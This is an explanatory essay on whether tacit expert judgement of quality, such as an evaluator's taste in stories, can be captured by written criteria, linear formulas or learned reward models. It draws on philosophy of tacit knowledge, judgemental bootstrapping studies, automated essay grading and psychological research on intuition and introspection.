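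This is a strong argument against a page that would work for every possible reader, but it doesn't apply to a trained network. A computer's circuits carry out its instructions without a further rule about how to apply them, so the regress stops in the machine's construction, much as it stops in a person's training. If Ryle is right that good human judges don't work by consulting rules, then it is no objection to a network that nobody can find the rule it consults.

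Wittgenstein's pupil does pose a problem for networks, though, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit equally well with the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. She also describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because they all carried the same watermark. An evaluator's past choices also fit many functions, which may give different results for the next story. Human apprentices learn from a finite number of examples too, and usually go on to judge as their teachers would, but we can only find out whether a network does by testing it on new cases.

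### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that there are three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective. A machine faces a different obstacle with each.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise others need it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe an early gas laser that many scientists failed to copy. Those who worked only from circuit diagrams put the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser mounted it upside down above the top electrode, as that group did. This kept a connecting lead short, which was essential, but scientists could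 copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked, and the explanation became widely known only later.

Lack of access keeps a machine from knowledge of this kind. It needs either the missing sentence or a good record of what the experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tests the use of such records in mathematics tutoring. Language models read conversations between expert tutors and students and wrote down the unstated knowledge they found. These notes improved tutoring responses more than the experts' own accounts of what they knew, and novices who trained with the notes came closer to the experts' scores. The notes resemble the half page that a critic might write after watching our evaluator for a month. The results suggest that someone else can put into words some of what experts leave unsaid, although the novices still needed enough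 sense to use the notes.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Collins's example is riding a bicycle. He argues that the physics can be fully explained, but that humans can't calculate fast enough to use it while riding. A machine would need suitable sensors, motors and processing speed. The need for a body seems a small obstacle to judging texts. A good ending might make the back of a reader's neck prickle, but a model without a body could learn which endings do that from readers' choices.

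Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living there. Collins contrasts a salute, which a soldier can perform correctly by repeating one movement, with a greeting, which has to change with the situation and can seem hostile or mad in the wrong place. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), Collins doesn't expect anyone to make such knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. To acquire it, a machine would have to keep taking part in the life of the society as it changes.

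Much of what people know about quality seems to be collective. A story whose narrator turns out to be dead may delight its first readers, but readers who have met the trick fifty times may groan, although the story hasn't changed. A reward model trained on the first readers' choices would keep rewarding the trick until someone retrained it on new labels. Like Walton's *Guernica* example, this shows that a model needs information about the audience, but it doesn't rule out a model that could predict the groan.

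Collins's own career also suggests that people can learn much of a community's knowledge through conversation. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes how, in the late 1990s, he found himself joining in technical conversations with physicists although he wasn't one. He calls this ability interactional expertise. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) mentions that he has twice passed a version of the Turing test in which he had to answer like a physicist. If a sociologist could learn that much from conversation without practising physics, a machine that had the right conversations might also learn a lot without a body or a laboratory. Collins still thinks he lacks something as a judge of papers, because he never served a general apprenticeship in physics.

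### Dreyfus and the failure of expert systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar ideas to criticise artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that this approach would fail because skilled people rely on know-how that comes from having a body and living in particular situations, and rules can't replace it. A person who walks into a room notices what matters, but a program would need a rule for what matters, another for when that rule applies, and so on, which is Ryle's regress again. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules, while experts respond directly to a situation because they have met so many like it.

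The history of expert systems supports him. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and encoded what they said as if–then rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) recounts that the resulting programs succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach.

Systems that learn from examples escape most of this criticism. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, judged positions using networks trained on expert games and on games it played against itself, and nobody can state the criteria those networks apply. Chuma and colleagues use AlphaGo to assess the economist Herbert Simon's reply to Polanyi. Polanyi had claimed that a scientist needs an unstated sense of the solution even to see a good problem. Simon answered that a scientist needs only a way to generate candidates, a test for recognising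 a solution, and rules of thumb, which people can state, to guide the search. Chuma and colleagues think that AlphaGo and its successors in mathematics prove Simon right about generating and testing but not about the rules of thumb, because unstated judgements inside the networks guide the search. Dreyfus attributed the same kind of judgement, made without rules that anyone can state, to human experts.

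The rules of Go, however, determine who wins, so a network with bad judgement loses games and training can correct it. The only test of a story is what readers think of it, so if a network learns from a reader's mistake, there is no final score to use to correct it.

In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother also pointed out that a neural network might generalise from its examples in ways that no human would. They doubted that it could share people's sense of similarity without being much more like a person. This is the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, but they also suggested that people continue from examples in the same way because of their human bodies and needs. Their argument is a good reason to check a reward model on unusual stories. But it makes success surprising, not impossible, and language models now share a great many human judgements about text without having bodies.

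### Can discrete rules express tacit knowledge at all?

Cheng draws a bolder conclusion from the failure of expert systems. If people could fully explain a large language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe everything it does. Cheng says such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, and that forty years of experience show expert systems are weaker than language models. Cheng therefore concludes that no such set can exist, and that the valuable abilities of language models are the ones that rules can't describe.

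The appeal to history is the weak step in the argument, because history shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker than today's language models. Most of the rules in those systems came from interviews with specialists, which Polanyi would have expected to miss a lot of what the specialists knew. Nobody has tried every possible set of rules, so a better set might still exist. The tutoring experiment is a small example of someone finding useful advice that the experts had not given.

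A language model running on a digital computer is already a set of discrete rules. It stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and a clerk with enough paper and a few million years could carry out its calculations by hand. The clerk would understand every instruction, such as "multiply these two numbers", without seeing why the model rates one story above another. So a long set of rules exists, but we have none short enough for a person to take in. Cheng's argument gives some reason to think that no short set would do as well.

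Cheng's second argument concerns why tacit knowledge is tacit. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, a cook called Ding carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, and so on back to his wrist. Cheng says that no list of if–then rules, however long, could describe the skill, because these quantities vary continuously and all depend on one another. Cheng means this to correct Collins, who treats the cyclist's problem as a lack of calculating speed.

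But scientists routinely describe continuous quantities that depend on one another. Each planet pulls on all the others, and a few equations describe how they move. The bicycle formula also relates continuous quantities. If–then rules can also approximate such a system as closely as anyone likes, although the list may become absurdly long. So Cheng gives at most a reason to think that a rubric of separate yes-or-no items may be a clumsy way to describe taste. The argument doesn't count against learned models, and Cheng doesn't intend it to, since the preprint presents language models as a success for Polanyi's idea.

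### Can a network know a rule tacitly?

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge as a case between a system that has a rule written inside it and one that merely behaves as if it followed a rule. The rule isn't written anywhere, but a structure inside the system plays the causal role a written rule would. As Budding explains, Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge.

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
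- Causal systematicity: cases that belong together in meaning go through the same internal mechanism. If a network answers "Paris" to ten different questions about where the tower is, one mechanism should be responsible for all ten answers. A network that has memorised ten separate answers fails.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together share some property inside the network, which sends them to that mechanism.

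Davies denied that neural networks of the usual kind could meet the last condition. A network represents the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no single internal property. Budding replies that the property need not be identical. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send similar inputs through the same processing.

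Closeness makes shared processing plausible but doesn't guarantee it, so Budding's argument depends heavily on her evidence, which comes from Meng and colleagues. In 2022 they altered a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then tended to answer "Rome" to reworded questions as well, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. We would expect this if one mechanism had handled all the questions about the tower. But the results weren't perfect, and Hase and colleagues later found that edits worked about as well in parts of the network where Meng's method had not located the fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

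She also sets aside whether a structure like this should be called "knowledge". It isn't tacit in quite Polanyi's sense, because no person is attending to a whole by relying on its parts. A fact about a tower is also much simpler than a judgement of quality. To extend her case to our evaluator, researchers would need to find the part of a reward model that responds to unfair clues, change it, and check that the verdicts change on all stories with unfair clues and on no others.

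A reward model can predict well without passing that test, but the test would help explain why it predicts well. If one mechanism handles unfair clues wherever they occur, we have some reason to trust the model on the next story that contains them, which we wouldn't have if it had memorised a thousand separate stories.

### The paper that physicists didn't read

Collins and Thorne argue from a real case of expert judgement. For a 2014 study, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, which claimed that the standard type of detector couldn't work as intended. One of the physicists remarked that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they still chose not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had achieved little, the journal and the paper mostly cited the same small group of people, and the paper looked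 like a familiar sort of attack on relativity. Some also mentioned its style.

According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgements by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Language models learn from written text and take no part in these conversations. A model may still find statistical traces of the same distinctions, but Collins and Thorne object that judging by statistics would mean rejecting every new idea, since almost nothing has been written about an idea when it is new. Physicists sometimes consider a wild idea, especially if it comes from someone they respect.

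Several of the physicists' reasons are less hidden than this suggests, since a program can look up a journal, an author's record and a pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that it is hard to say how much self-citation, for example, is too much, but a model could learn a threshold from the physicists' decisions if someone recorded enough of them. The important difference between preference labels and ordinary training text is that the labels record the group's verdicts even if its conversations go unrecorded. Collins and Thorne themselves expect that models will soon be able to learn from speech, and they imagine placing one among physicists to see what it learns. They think it would need the kind of structured upbringing that human scientists get.

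Collins and Thorne's main experiment uses the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three boxes holds a car, and the other two hold a goat each. A contestant hoping for the car picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set their version after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 language models they asked recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might rather have a goat, though all ten people whose answers they counted did.

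The contrast is striking, but the test was small and did not treat the people and the models quite equally. The researchers explained the original puzzle to the people first, and they dropped four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. They also predict that models will soon solve the puzzle by absorbing what people write about it. On this view, a later success would be treated as borrowing, even though a failure counts against the model. Telling borrowing from understanding would require a steady supply of new puzzles that never appear on the internet.

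The newer study by Collins and colleagues gives evidence on both sides. Two physicists gave ChatGPT's answers to five questions about the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, between 6 and 10 out of 10. Most marks fell to zero when the team gave the system ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. So the unaltered model could mostly reproduce the mainstream view where plenty of people had written it down. Models did worse away from the written record, when the team asked several to write up the discovery of a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun, circling a huge black hole. Only one or two pointed out that no neutron star can be that heavy, and none pointed out that the detector couldn't have picked up such a system. The prompt presented the discovery as a fact, which may have discouraged objections, but a physicist would presumably have objected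 anyway.

### Written criteria and learned predictions

There is a strong case that written criteria for quality can't be complete. Better computers won't weaken it, because applying the criteria takes judgement that the criteria can't supply, and readers' expectations will change after the criteria are written. Incomplete criteria can still be useful among people with similar training.

The case against prediction is weaker. None of these philosophers and sociologists has identified a verdict that no function could match. They do give good reasons to expect a model to make mistakes on stories unlike those in its training data, after tastes have changed, and in communities whose judgements nobody has recorded. Only tests can show how many mistakes it makes in these cases.

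## Can a simple formula reproduce an expert's judgement?

Psychologists were testing whether short equations could reproduce experts' judgements long before anyone trained a reward model. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models to find out how corn judges rated corn. A linear model multiplies each of a few measurements by a weight and adds up the results.

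### Replacing the judge with an equation

Psychologists call the method judgemental bootstrapping. Suppose our evaluator marks a hundred stories out of ten. An assistant scores the same stories on three cues, the visible features she may be relying on: how fair the clues are, how surprising the ending is and how good the prose is. Regression, a standard statistical procedure, then finds the weights $b$ that bring an equation's marks as close as possible to hers:

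$$\text{mark} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{clues} + b_2 \times \text{surprise} + b_3 \times \text{prose}$$

From then on, the assistant scores the cues of each new story and uses the equation to mark it in her place. She never has to state her weights or even know that she has any.

An equation that copies an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. If she marks the same story once when she is fresh and again when she is tired, she may give it two different marks. That difference has nothing to do with the story, so it can only make her less accurate, and the equation removes it. But the equation also loses anything she notices that a weighted sum can't express, such as a surprise that works only because the clues were fair. The equation is more accurate than she is if removing her inconsistency improves accuracy more than losing those observations reduces it.

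Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with equations fitted to each one's ratings. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with these diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the equations, and 25 of the 29 equations correlated better than the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the equations still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

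He used a formula that separates a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's judgements. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between their prediction errors, so it reflects insight that the expert's weighted sum misses. If that sum replaces the expert, $R_s$ is 1 and the accuracy is $G R_e$.

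With Goldberg's averages, that is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinicians followed their weighted sums imperfectly, with an $R_s$ of 0.77, which reduces 0.31 to 0.24. Their insight beyond the sum adds back about 0.05. (The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the observed 0.28 because these are rounded averages.) So the clinicians saw something that the equations missed, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

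The 0.77 measures how well the equations reproduced the clinicians' verdicts, not whether those verdicts were correct. Goldberg says that for many common clinical decisions, a linear equation predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeated ratings would.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked even better than modelling their judgements. The average rating of all 29 clinicians correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for an equation fitted to that average. The equation didn't help because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings.

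The equations' advantage extends beyond psychiatry. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks or experimental settings and almost 320,000 judgements. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and an estimated 0.64 for the models of them, though Karelaia and Hogarth note that a real test needs new cases. The models' advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise, and when they had to work out the cues for themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. Both conditions apply to an experienced reader of stories. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, add that models did better when checked against an objective outcome than against a subjective one.

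### Do the expert's weights matter?

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a test that casts doubt on the idea that the equation extracts the expert's wisdom and discards the noise. He and Bernard Corrigan built models with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that better exam results always counted in an applicant's favour. They also built models that gave every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome in each case.

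| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

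Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights beat both every time. Dawes concludes that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The figure of 0.19 for faculty ratings is uncertain because it is based on only 23 students.

An invented example shows why addition is forgiving. The assistant scores four stories from 1 to 5 on each cue and adds the scores.

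| Story | Clues | Surprise | Prose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Our evaluator read B last, when she was tired, and ranked it below C. A large panel of readers later ranked the stories A, B, C, D. The formula orders all six pairs as the panel did, while she ordered five that way. The formula's weights could be badly wrong without changing its ranking, since B stays ahead of C until surprise counts more than three times as much as each of the other cues. Getting a cue's direction wrong does more harm. If the assistant subtracts surprise instead of adding it, A and B tie and D moves ahead of C.

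The assistant was right not to fit the weights to her marks. The equation has three weights and a constant, so with four stories regression could match her marks exactly, including the one she gave when she was tired. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they do better on new cases than equal weights. If one of the cues had been a word count, the assistant would have needed to standardise the scores first, measuring each as its distance from the average in units of the typical spread. Otherwise the word count would have outweighed the other cues.

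Weights matter most in the hard cases, where two competent stories are each better on different cues. If one story is better on every cue, any positive weights will rank it first.

### What the formula leaves to people

Dawes thinks experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In a study of Hodgkin's disease he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the recorded features did.

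The doctors still had to make the observations that the equation added up. Similarly, someone has to read a story and rate its features before a formula can use them. An assistant who rates the fairness of a story's clues as 4 is exercising the kind of taste that Sibley thought no list of plain features could replace. A reward model doesn't need this step because it works directly from the text.

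These studies also needed an outcome to check predictions against, such as a diagnosis or a student's grades. Without one, researchers can show that an equation agrees with the expert, but not that it is more accurate. Unlike a game of Go, a story has no such outcome, so judgements of its quality can be checked only against the opinions of more readers.

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected the data that Goldberg used, had described another limit in 1954. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor tells you that he has just broken his leg. You would ignore the equation, because it has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in most cases. Similarly, a story may score 13 out of 15 and turn out to be copied word for word from a published author.

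This doesn't mean that experts should overrule a formula whenever they feel a case is special. *Clinical–Statistical Controversy* reports that the statistical method equalled or beat clinicians in every early comparison, even though the clinicians had extra information in several of them. The clinicians presumably spotted some real exceptions, but also acted on hunches that were no better than the formula. Still, people find a formula's odd mistakes hard to forgive. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician was known to have beaten it.

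Broken-leg cases, in which a formula fails because it leaves out a decisive fact, are rare when nobody gains by creating them. But writers paid by their total cue score would be tempted to create them, like the potter with a bonus for delicate vases.

### Formulas for beauty and wine

In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), the Harvard mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed a formula for beauty that he didn't derive from any judge's verdicts:

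$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

$M$ is the aesthetic measure, $O$ is order and $C$ is complexity. According to Monoskop's *George David Birkhoff*, a polygon's complexity is its number of edges, and its order depends on features such as vertical symmetry and whether the shape looks stable. A square earns six points for order and has four edges, so its measure is 6/4 = 1.5, the highest of any polygon. Other rectangles have less rotational symmetry, so they earn five points and have a measure of 5/4 = 1.25.

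Douchova (2015) points out that the definitions of order and complexity change with the type of object. Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011) gives two of the results, 0.80 for a Ming jar and 0.83 for the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan". Because the definitions differ, these scores don't show that the poem is slightly more beautiful than the jar.

Birkhoff relied largely on his own sense of beauty to check the results, and Studio International (1972) says he never tested the formula. From the 1930s, other researchers tested it by asking people which shapes they preferred, and they found little support for it. One of them, the psychologist Hans Eysenck, argued that multiplying order by complexity fitted people's preferences better than dividing order by complexity. If he was right, Birkhoff was wrong about the direction of complexity's effect, a mistake that would also undermine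 a formula that added the two cues.

The review *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure* (1934) raises a deeper doubt. It questions whether analysing separate factors can explain the "fused whole" of a poem. The formula's failure is weak evidence for that view, because the formula failed on polygons too. Some had also hoped it would guide artists as well as rank their work. Science News' *A Measure of Beauty* quotes the promise that an artist could test his creations against the formula as well as against his own feeling. Birkhoff was more careful when he advised on cinema screens, and said that the square, though the ideal polygon, was not necessarily the best shape for a screen.

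The economist Orley Ashenfelter had more success with wine, partly because he fitted his formula to data. Red Bordeaux takes years to mature, and critics try to judge a vintage while the wine is still harsh. Ashenfelter ignored the taste and regressed the later auction prices of vintages on their age and the weather. In the version he published with two colleagues in 1995, prices were about 85% higher with an extra degree Celsius in the growing season and about a third lower with an extra 100 millimetres of rain around the harvest. Age and weather together accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in log price between vintages. Some critics scorned the idea of rating a wine without drinking it.

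The formula predicts the price of a vintage, which depends on reputation and scarcity as well as taste. It also can't distinguish a good bottle from a bad one made in the same year. But it is unusually hard to manipulate, because it relies on the weather, which winemakers can't change to get a higher score.

### Computers that grade essays

Writers, however, control every word that an essay-grading program counts. Ellis Page, a former English teacher, built the first well-known program of this kind in the 1960s. It relied on what he called "proxes", features that a computer could count and that tend to accompany the qualities graders care about, such as good diction. They included essay length, the number of commas and average word length. Page set their weights by regression on human grades, so this was judgemental bootstrapping with a computer, rather than an assistant, scoring the cues.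 The program agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, began using a program called e-rater alongside human graders for a business-school admissions test. In early trials its score was within one point of a human grader's, on a six-point scale, for roughly nine essays in ten. But if 90% of essays deserve a 3, 4 or 5, a program that gives every essay a 4 will do as well. Programs also did well in stricter comparisons. In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine systems on more than 20,000 school essays and concluded that their scores were similar to those of human graders.

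Les Perelman, who had directed MIT's writing programme, objected that the systems largely rewarded length. When ETS invited experts to fool e-rater around 2000, one had already got the top score by repeating the same passage dozens of times. Perelman also found that e-rater didn't penalise false statements, so a student could give the wrong date for a war without losing marks.

In 2014 he and a group of students at MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user types up to three keywords, and the program produces a meaningless essay of grammatical sentences full of rare words. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that one commercial grading system gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 points out of 6. Through an online practice service for a graduate admissions test, e-rater gave other BABEL essays top or nearly top marks.

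The practice service used only the machine's score. In the real test, a human grader also read each essay and would have noticed that a BABEL essay was nonsense. ETS researchers later built a filter that recognised BABEL essays almost perfectly, but it targeted only that generator and left the scoring formula unchanged. We can also learn little from BABEL about language-model judges, which are much better at detecting nonsense than programs that count features.

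The systems could agree closely with human graders and still give high marks to nonsense. Students who write long essays with a wide vocabulary usually have more to say, so length and vocabulary predict the grade in ordinary essays. BABEL's essays had both features but no meaning, and the systems had learned from few human-graded essays like them. The programs could predict grades for students who were trying to write well, but a student who was trying to raise the score could add length and rare words instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

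## How reliable are immediate judgements, and does explaining them change them?

A model fitted to someone's verdicts learns her consistent mistakes along with her insight, so the quality of those verdicts matters. Our evaluator chose the second story at once and couldn't say why. Psychologists have studied when a quick verdict like hers deserves trust, and what happens to it when someone asks her to explain it.

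### When can we trust intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began work on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually after thinking of only one option. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

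They found they both accepted Herbert Simon's view of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog.

Recognition of this kind needs a regular environment, with cues that reliably predict what happens next, even if nobody can name them. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders usually have both. Stock pickers lack the regular environment, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward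 were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and made his own predictions come true.

A judge's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein say that a correct intuition feels no different from a mistaken one, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality. They would ask what the judge has had the chance to learn and ignore how sure she feels.

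If our evaluator has edited a magazine for twenty years, she has had feedback from readers, though it was slow and hard to interpret. The labelling job itself may give her very little. After she picks a story, the next pair appears, and she doesn't learn whether other readers agreed unless someone tells her. A thousand such comparisons could make her faster and more confident without improving her judgement.

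People can still be skilled at judging quality by eye. A review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found that livestock judges and grain inspectors performed well, while college admissions officers and personnel selectors performed poorly. Kahneman and Klein add that experts are usually better at some parts of their work than others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Perhaps a good judge of plots can likewise be a poor judge of dialogue.

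### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether experienced wine judges would give the same wine the same score. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including three glasses poured from the same bottle. The test ran from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges a year.

Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, much as the story scale worked better when some of the stories were poor.

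A test like this needs no agreed measure of quality, since a judge who gives one bottle both a bronze and a gold must have been wrong at least once. Passing it doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because she could be consistently wrong. But inconsistency limits accuracy. In standard test theory, the correlation between a judge's scores and anything else can't exceed the square root of the correlation between her own repeated scores. If her repeated scores correlate at 0.5, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with them at no more than about 0.71. The same limit applies to a reward model's predictions of her scores.

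Kahneman and Klein's conditions offer an explanation. In an ordinary competition nobody tells a judge that wines 7 and 22 were the same, so he can't learn from the mistake. The format may also contribute, because scoring 30 wines in a row tires the palate and a repeated wine is tasted after a different wine each time. Hodgson's result is a reason to distrust scores given in long sessions, but someone choosing between two glasses might do better.

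### Reasons people make up

Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes their best-known experiment, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings.

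So those reasons were wrong, however sincerely people gave them. It is less clear how far the result applies when the items really differ. A reader may, for example, notice an unfair clue and correctly report that it put her off. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can observe their feelings, and denied only that they can observe the processes that produce those feelings. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later objected that "process" was unclear and that clean tests of introspection are hard to design. In 2002 Wilson conceded that the 1977 claims had gone too far. A weaker claim still holds, which is that a person can sincerely give a plausible but false reason and may be unable to tell that it is false.

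Other people can sometimes work out the basis for a judgement when the person who made it can't. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first couldn't say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned them about particular babies and identified a range of cues from their answers. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the cues to train new staff. A nurse's explanation of her judgement can be tested by checking whether the cues occur with infection, but nobody can check a reader's reasons for preferring a story in that way.

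### Does analysing reasons change the verdict?

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that asking people for reasons can change their judgements, which would not happen if people only made up the reasons after judging. They had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts. Their average correlation with the experts was about 0.11, compared with 0.55 (a figure repeated in Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*) for students who simply tasted the jams.

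In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to features that don't matter much, and that rating everything tends to moderate people's judgements, so that they distinguish less between the options.

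Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for these judgements. "Expert opinion" about the courses meant evaluations by other students, and someone who prefers a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson also raised this doubt in a later study with five colleagues, which instead used people's own satisfaction some weeks later as the standard.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 female undergraduates. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies. The experimenter then let each student take a poster home and left the room while she chose. Twenty of the 21 students who hadn't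 analysed their reasons took a painting (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%).

About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned and reached 40 of them. She asked whether the poster was on the wall, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. Students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied than the others, by an average of about half a standard deviation per question. The two groups had rated their posters equally highly when they chose them.

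Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Someone may like a Monet at first sight, but when asked why, she may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject. She then adopts the opinion that her reasons imply. After a few weeks at home she has forgotten those reasons, judges pictures as she did before, and regrets choosing the cat poster over the Monet.

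Among the students who took a painting, those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied than the others, although they hadn't been led to choose the cat. A worse choice may therefore not have caused the whole effect. The comparison is weak, though, because these subgroups are small and the students sorted themselves into them.

The jam and poster results come from groups of about two dozen people, and Wilson worked on all three studies, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve little weight. A related effect has been tested on a much larger scale. Jonathan Schooler, who also worked on the jam and poster studies, found in 1990 that describing a face in words made people worse at recognising it. In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated that experiment and found the effect again, though its size depended heavily on when people wrote the description.

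Explaining a judgement may change it less when the judge knows the subject well. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and two colleagues, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons. People who knew a lot didn't, because the reasons they thought of agreed with what they already felt. If the same is true of fiction, asking for reasons would harm a casual reader's judgement more than an editor's.

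### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

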